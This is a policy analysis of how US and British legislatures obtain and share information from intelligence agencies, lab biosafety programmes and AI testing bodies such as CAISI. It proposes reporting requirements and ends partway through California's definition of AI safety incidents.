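The Senate committee's study, whose summary became public in December 2014, drew on more than six million pages of CIA records. Its staff found that the CIA had repeatedly given inaccurate information about the programme to Congress, the White House and the Justice Department, including about whether the techniques produced intelligence that officials could not have got otherwise. An appendix compares Hayden's closed testimony of April 2007 with the agency's records. For example, Hayden testified that the CIA carefully screened the people who questioned detainees, but the records showed that some had histories that should have ruled them out.

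In its reply, the CIA accepted that it had been unprepared to run the programme, had managed it badly and had sometimes described it inaccurately. It denied that it had systematically and intentionally misled anyone. It maintained that detainees had provided useful intelligence after the techniques were used, but said no one could know whether other methods would have worked. The committee's Republicans objected that its staff had not interviewed the officials involved, whom the Justice Department was investigating during part of the committee's inquiry.

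The lack of interviews weakens the finding about intentions. It matters less for the finding about accuracy, because the staff could compare the agency's statements with its own cables, though only after gaining access to the records years later. The few members who attended the early briefings had nothing to compare the statements with and could not ask an investigator to check them.

### Phone records and a false answer in public

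After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records listed the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. At first the collection was part of a secret surveillance programme that the president had authorised and only a few members of Congress knew about.

In July 2003, Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter about the surveillance. He explained that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate what he had heard without staff or counsel. He locked away a copy of the letter, which became public in December 2005, after The New York Times revealed part of the programme.

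From 2006 a secret court approved the collection of phone records under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which lets the government obtain business records for terrorism investigations. When section 215 came up for renewal in 2011, most members of Congress did not know about the bulk collection, according to Hathaway, Kuehne and colleagues in *Congressional Oversight of Modern Warfare*. Committee members had to fight to let other members read a document describing it, and then only in a secure room. The House Intelligence Committee held briefings but did not pass on the offer to read the document to the rest of the House. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that section 215 did not authorise the collection. It rejected the argument that Congress had approved the collection by renewing the law, since many members had not known about it.

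Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, knew about the collection but could not describe it. At an open hearing on 12 March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", then "not wittingly". Wyden had sent him the question a day earlier, and Wyden's staff gave Clapper's office a chance to correct the answer afterwards, but it did not do so publicly. In June, newspapers published a court order that revealed the collection. Clapper then apologised for a "clearly erroneous" answer and said he had been thinking of a different programme.

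Whatever Clapper intended, his colleagues and several senators in the room could tell that the answer was wrong. Secrecy rules kept the senators from correcting it, so the public hearing left the rest of Congress worse informed than if nobody had asked. Legislators could guard against this by requiring a witness to correct a false public statement within a set number of days, with a classified correction going to every member if the facts are secret.

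Public knowledge of the program also led to outside review, which the committees had lacked. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015.

### Silos between committees

Congress often responds to failures like these by requiring more reports. Hathaway and colleagues argue that this has created a different problem, because each new report tends to go only to the committee that required it. The Armed Services committees write the annual defence bill, one of the few bills that pass every year, so they receive most of the reports on cyber operations, drone strikes and special forces. The intelligence committees guard their own reports closely, and the committees responsible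 for foreign relations receive very little.

The researchers begin with Niger, where fighters killed four American soldiers in October 2017. Senior senators complained that the Pentagon had not kept them informed. A former congressional staff member told the researchers that the Pentagon had notified Congress of the activities in Niger, but in separate pieces under separate legal authorities, and that "no one was in a position to put those pieces together".

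Members who sit on two committees cannot easily share what they learn in one with the other. After an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassim Soleimani in January 2020, Senator Tim Kaine knew about cyber operations against Iran from Armed Services briefings but could not mention them in the Foreign Relations Committee's discussions. In another case, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee was the only one of its members who knew about CIA drone strikes in Pakistan while the committee considered a large aid package for that country. One staffer had relevant information from an earlier job that he could not share with the member he worked for.

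The silos also benefit some committees and agencies. Committees compete for access, and a former White House official described them lobbying agencies to withhold information from rival committees. Agencies can cooperate with the committee they find friendliest and avoid the rest.

Hathaway and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of a single national security committee, because existing committees would never give up their powers and because the merged body would have too much to oversee. They propose four changes:

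- more members, including chairs and senior minority members, who sit on more than one of the relevant committees;
- joint briefings on subjects that cross committee boundaries;
- rules that let members share classified information with colleagues who need it for legislation;
- a Congressional National Security Council, where committee leaders would regularly tell each other about matters that affect the others' work.

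The evidence for silos comes largely from anonymous interviews with staff, who have reasons to want more access. It is speculative to suggest that better-informed committees might have prevented the deaths in Niger, since Congress rarely supervises single patrols. But the cases of members voting without relevant facts are specific and fit the record on phone data. The proposed council would need staff, money and chairs willing to share information, and it would have no power to make the chairs share. Joint briefings are the easiest change, because a drafter can require them by naming several committees. They also force agencies to settle their differences beforehand. A former staff member praised the joint briefings held after the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, because members could follow the operation from the intelligence to the raid.

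Congress could make more use of an existing law that requires the intelligence committees to alert their chamber, or any appropriate committee, to intelligence matters that need its attention.

### Leaks and political incentives

Agencies restrict briefings because every extra recipient could reveal a source, deliberately or by accident. The harm can be permanent, since a foreign government that learns how the United States obtained a fact can close off the source. Officials who expect leaks may also write less or stop briefing. In June 2025 the White House decided to limit the classified information it shared with Congress after an alleged intelligence leak. Axios' *Leaks are a problem* (2025) reported that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, asked what the president was hiding, while Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, blamed Democrats for the leak.

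It is hard to tell how often Congress is responsible for leaks. DiVoll, a former general counsel of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argues in *The "Full Access Doctrine"* that most have come from the executive branch, which also has far more people with access. Snider, who had worked for the same committee, concluded in 1997 that Congress had generally protected the intelligence it received. Neither finding shows that a particular disclosure to a large group would be safe. The case for restriction is strongest for names, methods and current operations, and much weaker for legal opinions. In 2012 the Obama administration gave two Senate committees a paper on the legality of killing American citizens who had joined al-Qaeda, on condition that they did not discuss it publicly. When NBC News published the paper the following February, the Federation of American Scientists said the condition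 was hard to justify by national security and easier to explain as a way to avoid controversy.

Interruptions can also happen for reasons unrelated to leaks. *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reported that lawmakers and their staff briefly stopped receiving reports from the office of the Director of National Intelligence after American military action in Iran in June 2025, and again after the capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Congress especially needed the reports at those times. The article's sources also said that tensions between that office and the CIA had done lasting damage, and that the CIA had stopped co-writing assessments with the council that combines the agencies' views. A committee that receives fewer joint assessments has to work out for itself where the agencies disagree.

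Members have little electoral reason to insist. Hathaway and colleagues note that voters seldom care about technical national security questions, and that members often hesitate to investigate a president from their own party. Secrecy weakens the incentive further, because a member who spends an afternoon reading in a secure room cannot tell constituents what it achieved. DiVoll calls intelligence oversight a lonely job, because the journalists and interest groups who find many of the problems in other policy areas cannot see the programmes. A public version of each report would give members something to discuss with voters and let outsiders help with oversight.

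### The Annual Threat Assessment

American intelligence agencies already publish one recurring report of this kind, the Annual Threat Assessment, which gives their collective view of the dangers facing the country. Their leaders answer questions about it at open hearings, which Congress made compulsory after the refusal of 2020. Clapper gave his false answer at the 2013 hearing on the assessment.

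The 2025 edition treats AI mainly as something foreign governments compete for and use. The agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. They also thought the Chinese military probably planned to use large language models to create fake news, impersonate people and support networks that carry out attacks. These judgments are useful and include degrees of likelihood, although readers differ over what a word like "probably" means. But the assessment covers threats from abroad and from criminals and terrorists, so a committee cannot rely on it to learn what American models can do or how well their developers control them.

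Because the assessment is public, members can compare each edition with the last, as their Dutch counterparts can. At the March 2025 hearing, Senator Angus King asked why climate change, which had appeared in earlier editions, was missing. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, replied that she did not recall instructing anyone to remove it.

### Britain's single committee

The British Parliament gives most of this work to one body, the Intelligence and Security Committee. Its nine members, drawn from both Houses, oversee the security service MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and other parts of government that do intelligence work. A member can therefore follow a subject from one agency to another, which members of an American committee often cannot. The Official Secrets Act binds the members, and they publish their reports after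 the government has asked for sensitive passages to be removed. Asterisks show readers where text is missing.

The British government has more control over Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee than an American president has over Congress. The prime minister nominates its members, although Parliament appoints them and they elect their own chair. Ministers can withhold some information, and the committee generally examines operations only after they have ended. In its inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees, the government restricted which intelligence officers it could question, and the committee stopped taking evidence and published what it had in 2018. The prime minister also decides when a report can be released. The committee sent its report on Russia to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election and a long delay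 in appointing a new committee.

Its experience suggests that putting all the information in one place helps only if the committee also controls what it publishes and whom it calls as witnesses. A legislature that copies the design could give the government a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to request deletions, after which the committee may publish.

### Choices for the drafter

The full committee of jurisdiction is a sensible default audience. A briefing requirement on AI should probably also name the intelligence, armed services and commerce committees, because models can affect all of their subjects, and should require a joint briefing at least once a year. If the agency needs to limit a particular fact to a smaller audience, the restriction should end automatically after 90 or 180 days unless the members who were told agree to extend it. That would give those members the choice that the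 sponsors of the 1980 law intended for them.

Staff matter as much as the number of members. Rockefeller needed an engineer and a lawyer in the room more than he needed other senators. The requirement could guarantee that each party brings at least two cleared staff members, one of them with technical training, and that they can take notes and keep them in the committee's safe. It should also call for a short written record of what the briefers said, which both sides check within a week. An agency may object that notes can leak, but without them the two sides can end up disputing what was said, as happened with the 2002 briefings.

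The unclassified text needs the most careful drafting, because most members, and all voters, will see nothing else. The Iraq paper went wrong in ways that a few sentences of law could have prohibited:

> The unclassified report shall state each principal finding with the same confidence as the classified annex. It shall name any agency or office that disagrees with a finding and summarise its reasons, unless the Director certifies to the committees that doing so would reveal a source or method. The report shall mark each place where classified material has been removed and list each subject that the previous year's report covered and this one does not.

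The agency would still decide what counts as a principal finding, so staff who have read the annex should compare the two texts before the agency publishes. They should read the annex to the end, since the doubts about uranium were at the back.

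## Making sure the agency knows: the record in laboratory biosecurity

The CIA had the records that would have corrected its briefings on interrogation. Officials who brief Congress on dangerous pathogens often lack such records, because they know only what laboratories notice and report, and the law requires only some laboratories to report.

### What the Select Agent Program covers

Congress created the present system in 2002, after letters containing anthrax spores killed five people the previous autumn. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it together as the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins. At the end of 2024 its list included the poison ricin and the agents that cause anthrax, smallpox, plague, Ebola, and diseases of livestock and crops. A laboratory that wants to keep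 any of them must register, describe the work, accept inspections and let the FBI check the records of everyone who will have access.

The list leaves out many microbes that can kill people. A laboratory that studies tuberculosis or the ordinary form of the virus that causes COVID-19 may need specially ventilated rooms but does not have to register. The only forms of the COVID-19 virus that the list covered were certain laboratory-made hybrids with the original SARS virus.

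Anyone who holds a listed agent, registered or not, must tell the program immediately about a theft, loss or release. A loss means the laboratory cannot account for some material. A release means the agent got past the primary barrier, such as a safety cabinet, or an accident exposed a worker to it. Needlesticks and bites from infected animals count as releases.

The government then reports to Congress every year. For two decades, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the law required the health secretary to report only the "number and nature" of these notifications. When a member of the public requested the reports, CDC (2017) found 38 pages for 2003 to 2015. The earliest report covered almost four years, although the law required one every year. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2021), which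 covers 2020, also became public through a records request.

In December 2022 Congress amended *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, section 262a of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, to require the secretary to also describe what the department did about the incidents and any "gaps, challenges, or limitations" in getting laboratories to follow safety practices consistently. The report goes to the Senate health committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If a federal laboratory reports a theft, loss or release, the secretary must notify both committees within 72 hours and update them within another 14 days.

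Federal bodies make up only about 13 per cent of registered institutions, so Congress may not hear of an accident at a university or a company until the annual report. Under a separate rule in the U.S. Code, the Defense Department has 45 days after CDC receives a report to notify the defence committees, and it must do so only if the agent escaped secondary containment or exposed workers in a way that threatens public safety. News of an accident at an army laboratory could therefore reach the health committees within days and never reach the defence committees.

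### Why the yearly counts are hard to read

The program has also published an annual report since June 2016, when CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016) announced it as a way to improve public understanding. The 2023 figures come from a Federal Select Agent Program summary (2024), and the 2024 figures come from its full report.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported releases | 215 | 273 |
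| Reported losses | 8 | 9 |
| Reported thefts | 0 | 0 |
| Workers who fell ill after a release | 1 | 0 |
| Registered institutions | 226 | 230 |
| People approved for access | 8,599 | 8,902 |
| Inspections | 197 | 196 |

Reported releases rose by 27 per cent in a year when the number of people with access rose by less than 4 per cent. A member cannot tell from these figures whether the laboratories had become more dangerous.

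Most of the 2024 releases happened outside the laboratories that the program regulates. Unregistered institutions reported 190 and registered ones reported 83. The unregistered group includes clinical laboratories, whose staff may handle a patient's sample on an open bench before anyone realises what is in it. Unregistered laboratories gave medical checks or treatment to 876 people, compared with 69 at registered institutions. A rise in the total could mean that more patients arrived with dangerous infections. The report doesn't give the number of unregistered laboratories that handle such samples, so readers can't calculate a release rate for them.

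The word "release" is also broader than it sounds. The program agreed that 42 of the 273 releases posed little or no risk of exposing a worker. Judging from the totals, all 42 seem to have come from registered institutions, which would make them about half of those institutions' reports. No release in 2024 made anyone ill or spread beyond a laboratory, and most of the nine reported losses were record-keeping errors. A member who hears only the figure of 273 releases will probably picture something much worse.

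The counts may miss serious accidents, because laboratories report on themselves. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, at work. The university did not tell CDC until the following April, after an activist group had asked for its records. Inspectors can look for unreported accidents, but they will struggle to find a needlestick that nobody wrote down. According to *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), CDC worried that institutions with no reported incidents for several years might be under-reporting, and might pose more risk than those that reported regularly. A committee may therefore be wrong to praise a laboratory for its clean record.

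Even a complete count of accidents would not show how often they happen without a measure of how much work was done. The annual report gives the number of institutions, people, inspections and shipments, but not the total hours worked or experiments done. The number of people approved for access is a poor substitute, since one approved scientist may handle anthrax every day while another rarely works with it.

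Comparisons over time are also weaker because the program changed its list of agents on 16 January 2025, so the 2025 count will cover a different set of microbes. If the change removed one that laboratories often report, the total could fall without anyone being safer. The figures are also old by the time members see them. CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* gives 10 September 2025 as the release date of the 2024 edition, which was still the newest in July 2026. By then some of the accidents in it were two and a half years old.

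### How reports can double while accidents fall

Suppose laboratories have 200 accidents in a year and report 30 per cent of them, so the agency counts 60. The agency then issues clearer guidance, and its inspectors start asking to see accident logs. The next year laboratories have 160 accidents and report 75 per cent, so the agency counts 120. Reported accidents have doubled, although actual accidents have fallen by a fifth. Unreported accidents have dropped from 140 to 40, but this improvement would not appear in the annual report.

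A committee that sees only the reported counts, 60 and then 120, might hold an angry hearing and threaten the laboratories with the longest lists. If laboratories then go back to reporting 30 per cent of accidents, and real accidents rise back to 200, the count will halve to 60 and the members may believe that their hearing worked.

The amount of work can change the conclusion again. If the 200 accidents happened in 100,000 hours of laboratory work and the 160 in 50,000 hours, the rate rose from 2 to 3.2 accidents per 1,000 hours, even though the number of accidents fell.

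In 2009 GAO recommended that the health and agriculture departments define more clearly what counts as exposure to a select agent. The departments revised the definition in March 2010 and gave laboratories example scenarios. Any later rise in reports could have come partly from the new guidance. When an agency changes a definition or a form, it should tell the committee and say what effect it expects on the numbers. It can estimate the share of accidents that laboratories report by checking a random sample of the laboratories' own records, if the law lets it see them.

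### Laboratories that nobody counted

Scientists handle dangerous microbes in high-containment laboratories, which are rated biosafety level 3 or, for the most dangerous microbes, level 4. Construction of these laboratories sped up after the anthrax letters. GAO testified in 2007 that the number of level 4 laboratories had grown from 5 before the 2001 attacks to 15, including at least one still in planning. None of the 12 federal agencies it surveyed was responsible for tracking all the country's high-containment laboratories, and none knew how many there were or where. GAO could find information on laboratories registered for select agents or funded by the federal government, but much less on the rest.

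GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) recommended that the national security adviser choose a single body to count the laboratories, work out how many the country needed and assess their combined risk. White House staff gave no comments on the draft. They first responded in 2012, when they disagreed with the recommendation, and GAO eventually closed it as not implemented. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) repeated that no agency was responsible for assessing overall needs. GAO raised the subject again in July 2014 and, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*, described oversight as fragmented and self-policing.

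The legal position has changed little since. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory safety, and that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research unless it involves select agents. This limits what a committee can conclude from a quiet year in the program's report, because risky work may be going on outside the program.

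A national register would help thieves locate laboratories, and a count of buildings would reveal little about the work inside them. Congress has already addressed part of the security concern for select agents by exempting registration records and incident notifications from public records requests. Under the same section of the U.S. Code, this exemption gives agencies no authority to withhold anything from Congress.

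### Live anthrax and forgotten smallpox

In June 2014, scientists at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria to kill them, checked for growth, saw none and passed the material to colleagues in less secure laboratories. A week later, a worker found bacteria growing on plates that had stayed in an incubator longer than the procedure required. Dozens of employees may have been exposed to live anthrax, though none became ill. CDC's review disclosed earlier accidents, including a case in 2006 when one of its laboratories sent out live anthrax, believing it was dead. CDC also helped run the Select Agent Program, so Congress was relying on it to report accidents that could include those in its own laboratories.

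On 1 July 2014, staff clearing out a storage room at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland found vials from the 1950s labelled as smallpox, two of which contained live virus. Under an international agreement, only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, may keep smallpox virus. The program could not have counted the vials as lost because they were not on any inventory. A search of the institutes' other buildings later found more forgotten material, including a bottle of ricin about a century old.

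In May 2015 a private laboratory told CDC that it had grown live anthrax from a sample that the army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had supplied as dead. Dugway had irradiated its spores and tested them for survivors, but the tests had missed some. The Defense Department traced more than a decade of shipments and found that potentially live material had gone to nearly 200 laboratories in all 50 states and several foreign countries.

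An outside customer discovered the Dugway failure, and chance played a large part in the other two discoveries. The annual reports gave Congress little warning. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that nobody knew how many times between 2003 and 2015 laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely before treating it as harmless. One main reason was that the program's reporting form did not require laboratories to identify this kind of failure. Program officials counted 10 cases, and GAO found another 11. Congress could therefore have read every annual report without seeing that the same mistake kept happening. Another 2016 GAO report found that federal departments did not routinely pass laboratory inspection results to senior officials, who usually testify.

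Twelve years after the discovery of the smallpox vials, CDC proposed a form for reporting such finds. According to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by a training company, the government has learned of at least 100 discoveries of select agents in unregistered places since 2003. Some of the material had belonged to scientists who had left, and some was labeled with obsolete names. Laboratories had been reporting these discoveries on the form for thefts, losses and releases, which had no questions about how the material got there. The proposal would also state explicitly that anyone who finds such material must report it immediately. CDC accepted public comments until 9 November 2026.

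### New rules in 2025 and 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on biological research on 5 May 2025, a day before a Biden administration policy was due to take effect. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), ordered a suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, with serious consequences for society. It called for a replacement policy within 120 days and a strategy within 180 days to track such research when it has no federal funding, along with a proposal for any new law needed to do so. The proposal was to go to the president, so a committee would have to ask for it. Reason (2025) pointed out that only Congress could establish independent oversight outside the department that funds the research.

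The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It also requires institutions that receive federal life sciences funding to report each year on any such research, or research that might become it, that they fund from other sources. This should give agencies information about private funding that they did not have before. But a company or institute that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. The policy leaves private research to a working group, and according to a footnote, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research will require further legislation.

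Congress is not on the distribution list for the new information either. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb 2026) explains that funding agencies will send their annual reports to three White House offices. The executive order had called for a public source of information about the research that institutions report, but under the policy, agencies will treat reports on non-federal work as proprietary business information where appropriate. A new review body will publish an annual account of its recommendations.

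The policy does include one good check on self-reporting. Researchers must state in writing whether a proposed project falls within the definitions, and the review body may randomly audit up to 25 per cent of the negative answers each year, which tests projects that nobody flagged. But "may" and "up to" would allow the body to audit none. A statute could require it to audit at least 5 per cent and publish how many answers were wrong.

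The new figures could still be uneven because institutions may interpret the definitions differently. A project counts as potential gain-of-function research if it "could potentially result" in one of seven outcomes and have serious consequences for society. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the American Society for Microbiology considered the categories so broad that the ban would hinder responses to outbreaks. Institutions can also lose funding under the policy if they fail to recognise and report dangerous research they did not anticipate. This may make them more careful, but it could also make them reluctant to report a mistake they discover late. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees, so it is too early to judge the effect.

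### Asking what the agency does not collect

The 2022 amendment to the annual report asks about gaps, but only gaps in how consistently laboratories follow safety practices. An agency could answer that fully without mentioning the laboratories it knows nothing about. A drafter should ask about missing information directly, and give the agency the power to obtain it:

> The annual report shall list each type of facility, activity and incident that is relevant to the risk and on which the agency collects no information. For each, it shall state whether the agency lacks the legal authority, the money or a workable method, and how the missing information could change the report's conclusions. The report shall give each count of incidents with the amount of work in which they occurred, or state that the amount is unknown, and shall explain any change in definitions, forms or coverage since the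 previous report. The Director may require any person who carries out the covered activity, whether or not that person receives federal funds, to register, to report incidents and to provide the records needed to check those reports. The Director may not penalise a person solely for an accident reported on time, but may penalise a person who conceals one.

The agency needs the second paragraph as much as the first. GAO told Congress repeatedly that nobody had counted the high-containment laboratories, and the count was still missing because no agency had both the duty and the power to make one. For AI, where incident reporting rules are still new, the "covered activity" would have to include a developer's use of a model inside the company, or the agency would learn only about models that the public can already use.

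If the law protects people who report accidents on time, an institution could use a prompt report to escape the consequences of reckless work. The draft says "solely" so that the agency could still punish the recklessness itself. Companies will also object to the paperwork, and a drafter should ask for an estimate of the burden before the committee votes. CDC estimates that all the Select Agent Program's forms and records, including the proposed new form, would take 8,919 hours a year nationwide, about the working time of five people.

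## What legislators are told about AI today

Congress gets no regular briefing on AI models comparable to the quarterly cyber briefing. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests models, has many responsibilities, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that these are not set out in law. No statute therefore requires it to brief a committee on a schedule. As of December 2026, members of Congress learn about AI mainly from company staff, public documents, journalists and officials' replies to their letters.

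### Briefings from the companies

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reported that they discussed how their new models could affect cyber security, including in critical infrastructure. Anthropic had held back the public release of one model, Mythos Preview, because it could quickly find and exploit serious software flaws, while OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff.

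These briefings are fast. Staff could question a developer about a model's dangerous ability before the public could use the model, and no other office had cleared the answers. An agency that reports quarterly might not have covered the subject until months later.

But the companies choose whether to come, which committee to see and what to discuss. If a third developer stays away, the committee can't tell whether that developer has anything to report. Companies also have a stake in the laws these members will write, so a developer may play down a weak safeguard or play up an ability that impresses customers. A committee can correct some of this by sending every developer the same written questions in advance and keeping the written answers. The questions can cover unreleased models that developers use internally. Because the April briefings were classified, the staff who attended could not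 pass on what they heard to most colleagues.

Members of the Homeland Security Committee also attended a briefing on jailbroken models, which people have manipulated into ignoring their safeguards. The presenters demonstrated how someone could use these models to carry out a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary". Members will probably remember the demonstration much longer than a table of scores. It shows that a model can produce a harmful answer, but not how often such attempts succeed, whether the instructions would work, or how much they add to what an ordinary web search finds. Staff should ask the presenters about these points during the briefing.

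Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that the caucus plans to have developers, independent experts and officials brief lawmakers. Since members can join from any committee, it could spread information that would otherwise stay within one committee. But it is a voluntary group without a committee's power to subpoena witnesses, so it will hear only from people who agree to come.

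### CAISI's tests and the halt to its public reports

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, often before release, and it used to publish some of its findings. In a letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, listed two examples, the September 2025 and May 2026 evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026). Any member of Congress could read and quote these reports.

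On 9 June 2026 Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. The Journal's unnamed sources described a pause while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order, signed a week earlier, invites developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release. It also assigns a classified programme of cyber tests to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Some officials thought a new group was taking over work CAISI was already doing.

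Budd noted in his letter that the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers. He asked the White House to let CAISI keep working and publish where possible. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warned that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had lost a third of its staff, so one of the three bodies responsible for the new tests may struggle to do its share.

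CAISI has also been unstable. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and a successor left after a few months. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described the second departure as a resignation, but a letter by the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited public reports that the White House had ousted both leaders. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a news site, that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

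ABC News reported that by early November the administration had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent leader and had not resumed publishing. Its allocation was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

There are reasonable arguments for secrecy. A detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals, and a test loses its value once developers can train on the questions. Developers may also share more if they trust the government to keep it confidential. These arguments are much weaker for the facts that CAISI tested a particular model, on what date, and whether it found a serious problem. They don't justify withholding full results from members and staff with the necessary clearances. A committee could ask for a list of every evaluation CAISI has completed since June, with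 the reports in a classified annex.

A centre without stable leadership may learn less from developers, and a briefing cannot make up for that. The halt to publication mostly affects members outside the committees that receive classified material. Khanna, who sits on the House select committee on China, complained that CAISI would not publish its findings on how Chinese AI systems manipulate content. Yet the same letter quoted a preliminary evaluation by CAISI and its British counterpart, which found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Some results were evidently still getting out, but members could not count on seeing later ones.

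Writing CAISI into law would give it a firmer legal basis and give Congress a natural place to add a reporting requirement. The House Science Committee approved a bill to do so in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the AI bills cleared by committees over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

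### The framework and the senators' letter

The administration finished its framework for testing new models in August 2026. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Participating companies therefore knew how the government meant to test their models, while most of the legislators who fund the testing apparently did not. Legislators had faced the same problem with the presidential memorandum on cyber operations.

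Five Democratic senators had already tried sending a letter. On 12 June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security concern it did not disclose. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days of private negotiation.

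On 3 August, the senators wrote to six officials to ask what standards and legal powers the administration uses to restrict a model, which officials decide, and how a company can appeal (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Khanna set a similar deadline, 1 September, for answers to his questions about CAISI.

A letter is quick to write and can address events that no drafter foresaw. But officials have no legal duty to answer it on time, and senators in the minority generally cannot issue a subpoena on their own. The senators also wrote to six recipients and had to ask who was in charge, which suggests that responsibility was unclear. A reporting requirement would settle that by naming one official to answer for the government.

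Most of the senators' questions would be just as useful if asked every quarter. A committee could turn them into a standing list of every restriction the government has imposed on a model, formally or informally, with its start date, legal authority, reason and end date. Including informal restrictions is important because, according to the letter, OpenAI limited access to a new model in June after discussions with the administration, which a list of formal orders would probably have left out.

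### What state legislatures will receive

California's legislature will soon have a yearly written account of AI incidents, which Congress lacks. Under the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

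From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an anonymised and aggregated annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. The office may also pass individual incident reports to the legislature, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

Because statute requires the yearly report, it arrives in writing and doesn't depend on a minister's or a company's goodwill. But the report is anonymized, which limits its use. Only a few companies train the largest models, and if the report lists six incidents, a legislator won't know whether six developers had one each or one developer had all six. Those two cases call for different responses. The law also requires the report to cover only incidents, so the summaries on internal use could stay with the Office of Emergency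 Services. A California committee can ask the office to use its existing power to forward the most serious reports, and to say how many companies the totals involve.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the Californian law with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which also cover safety frameworks and incident reporting. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, her office said that a new office in the Department of Financial Services would issue annual reports.

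Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can reveal that a company is ignoring its own safety plan even when nothing has gone wrong. Legislators who want that information should make sure an audit summary reaches them as well as the regulator.

### Which incidents count

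All these reports depend on what the law calls a critical safety incident. In California the term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if it results in death or bodily injury;
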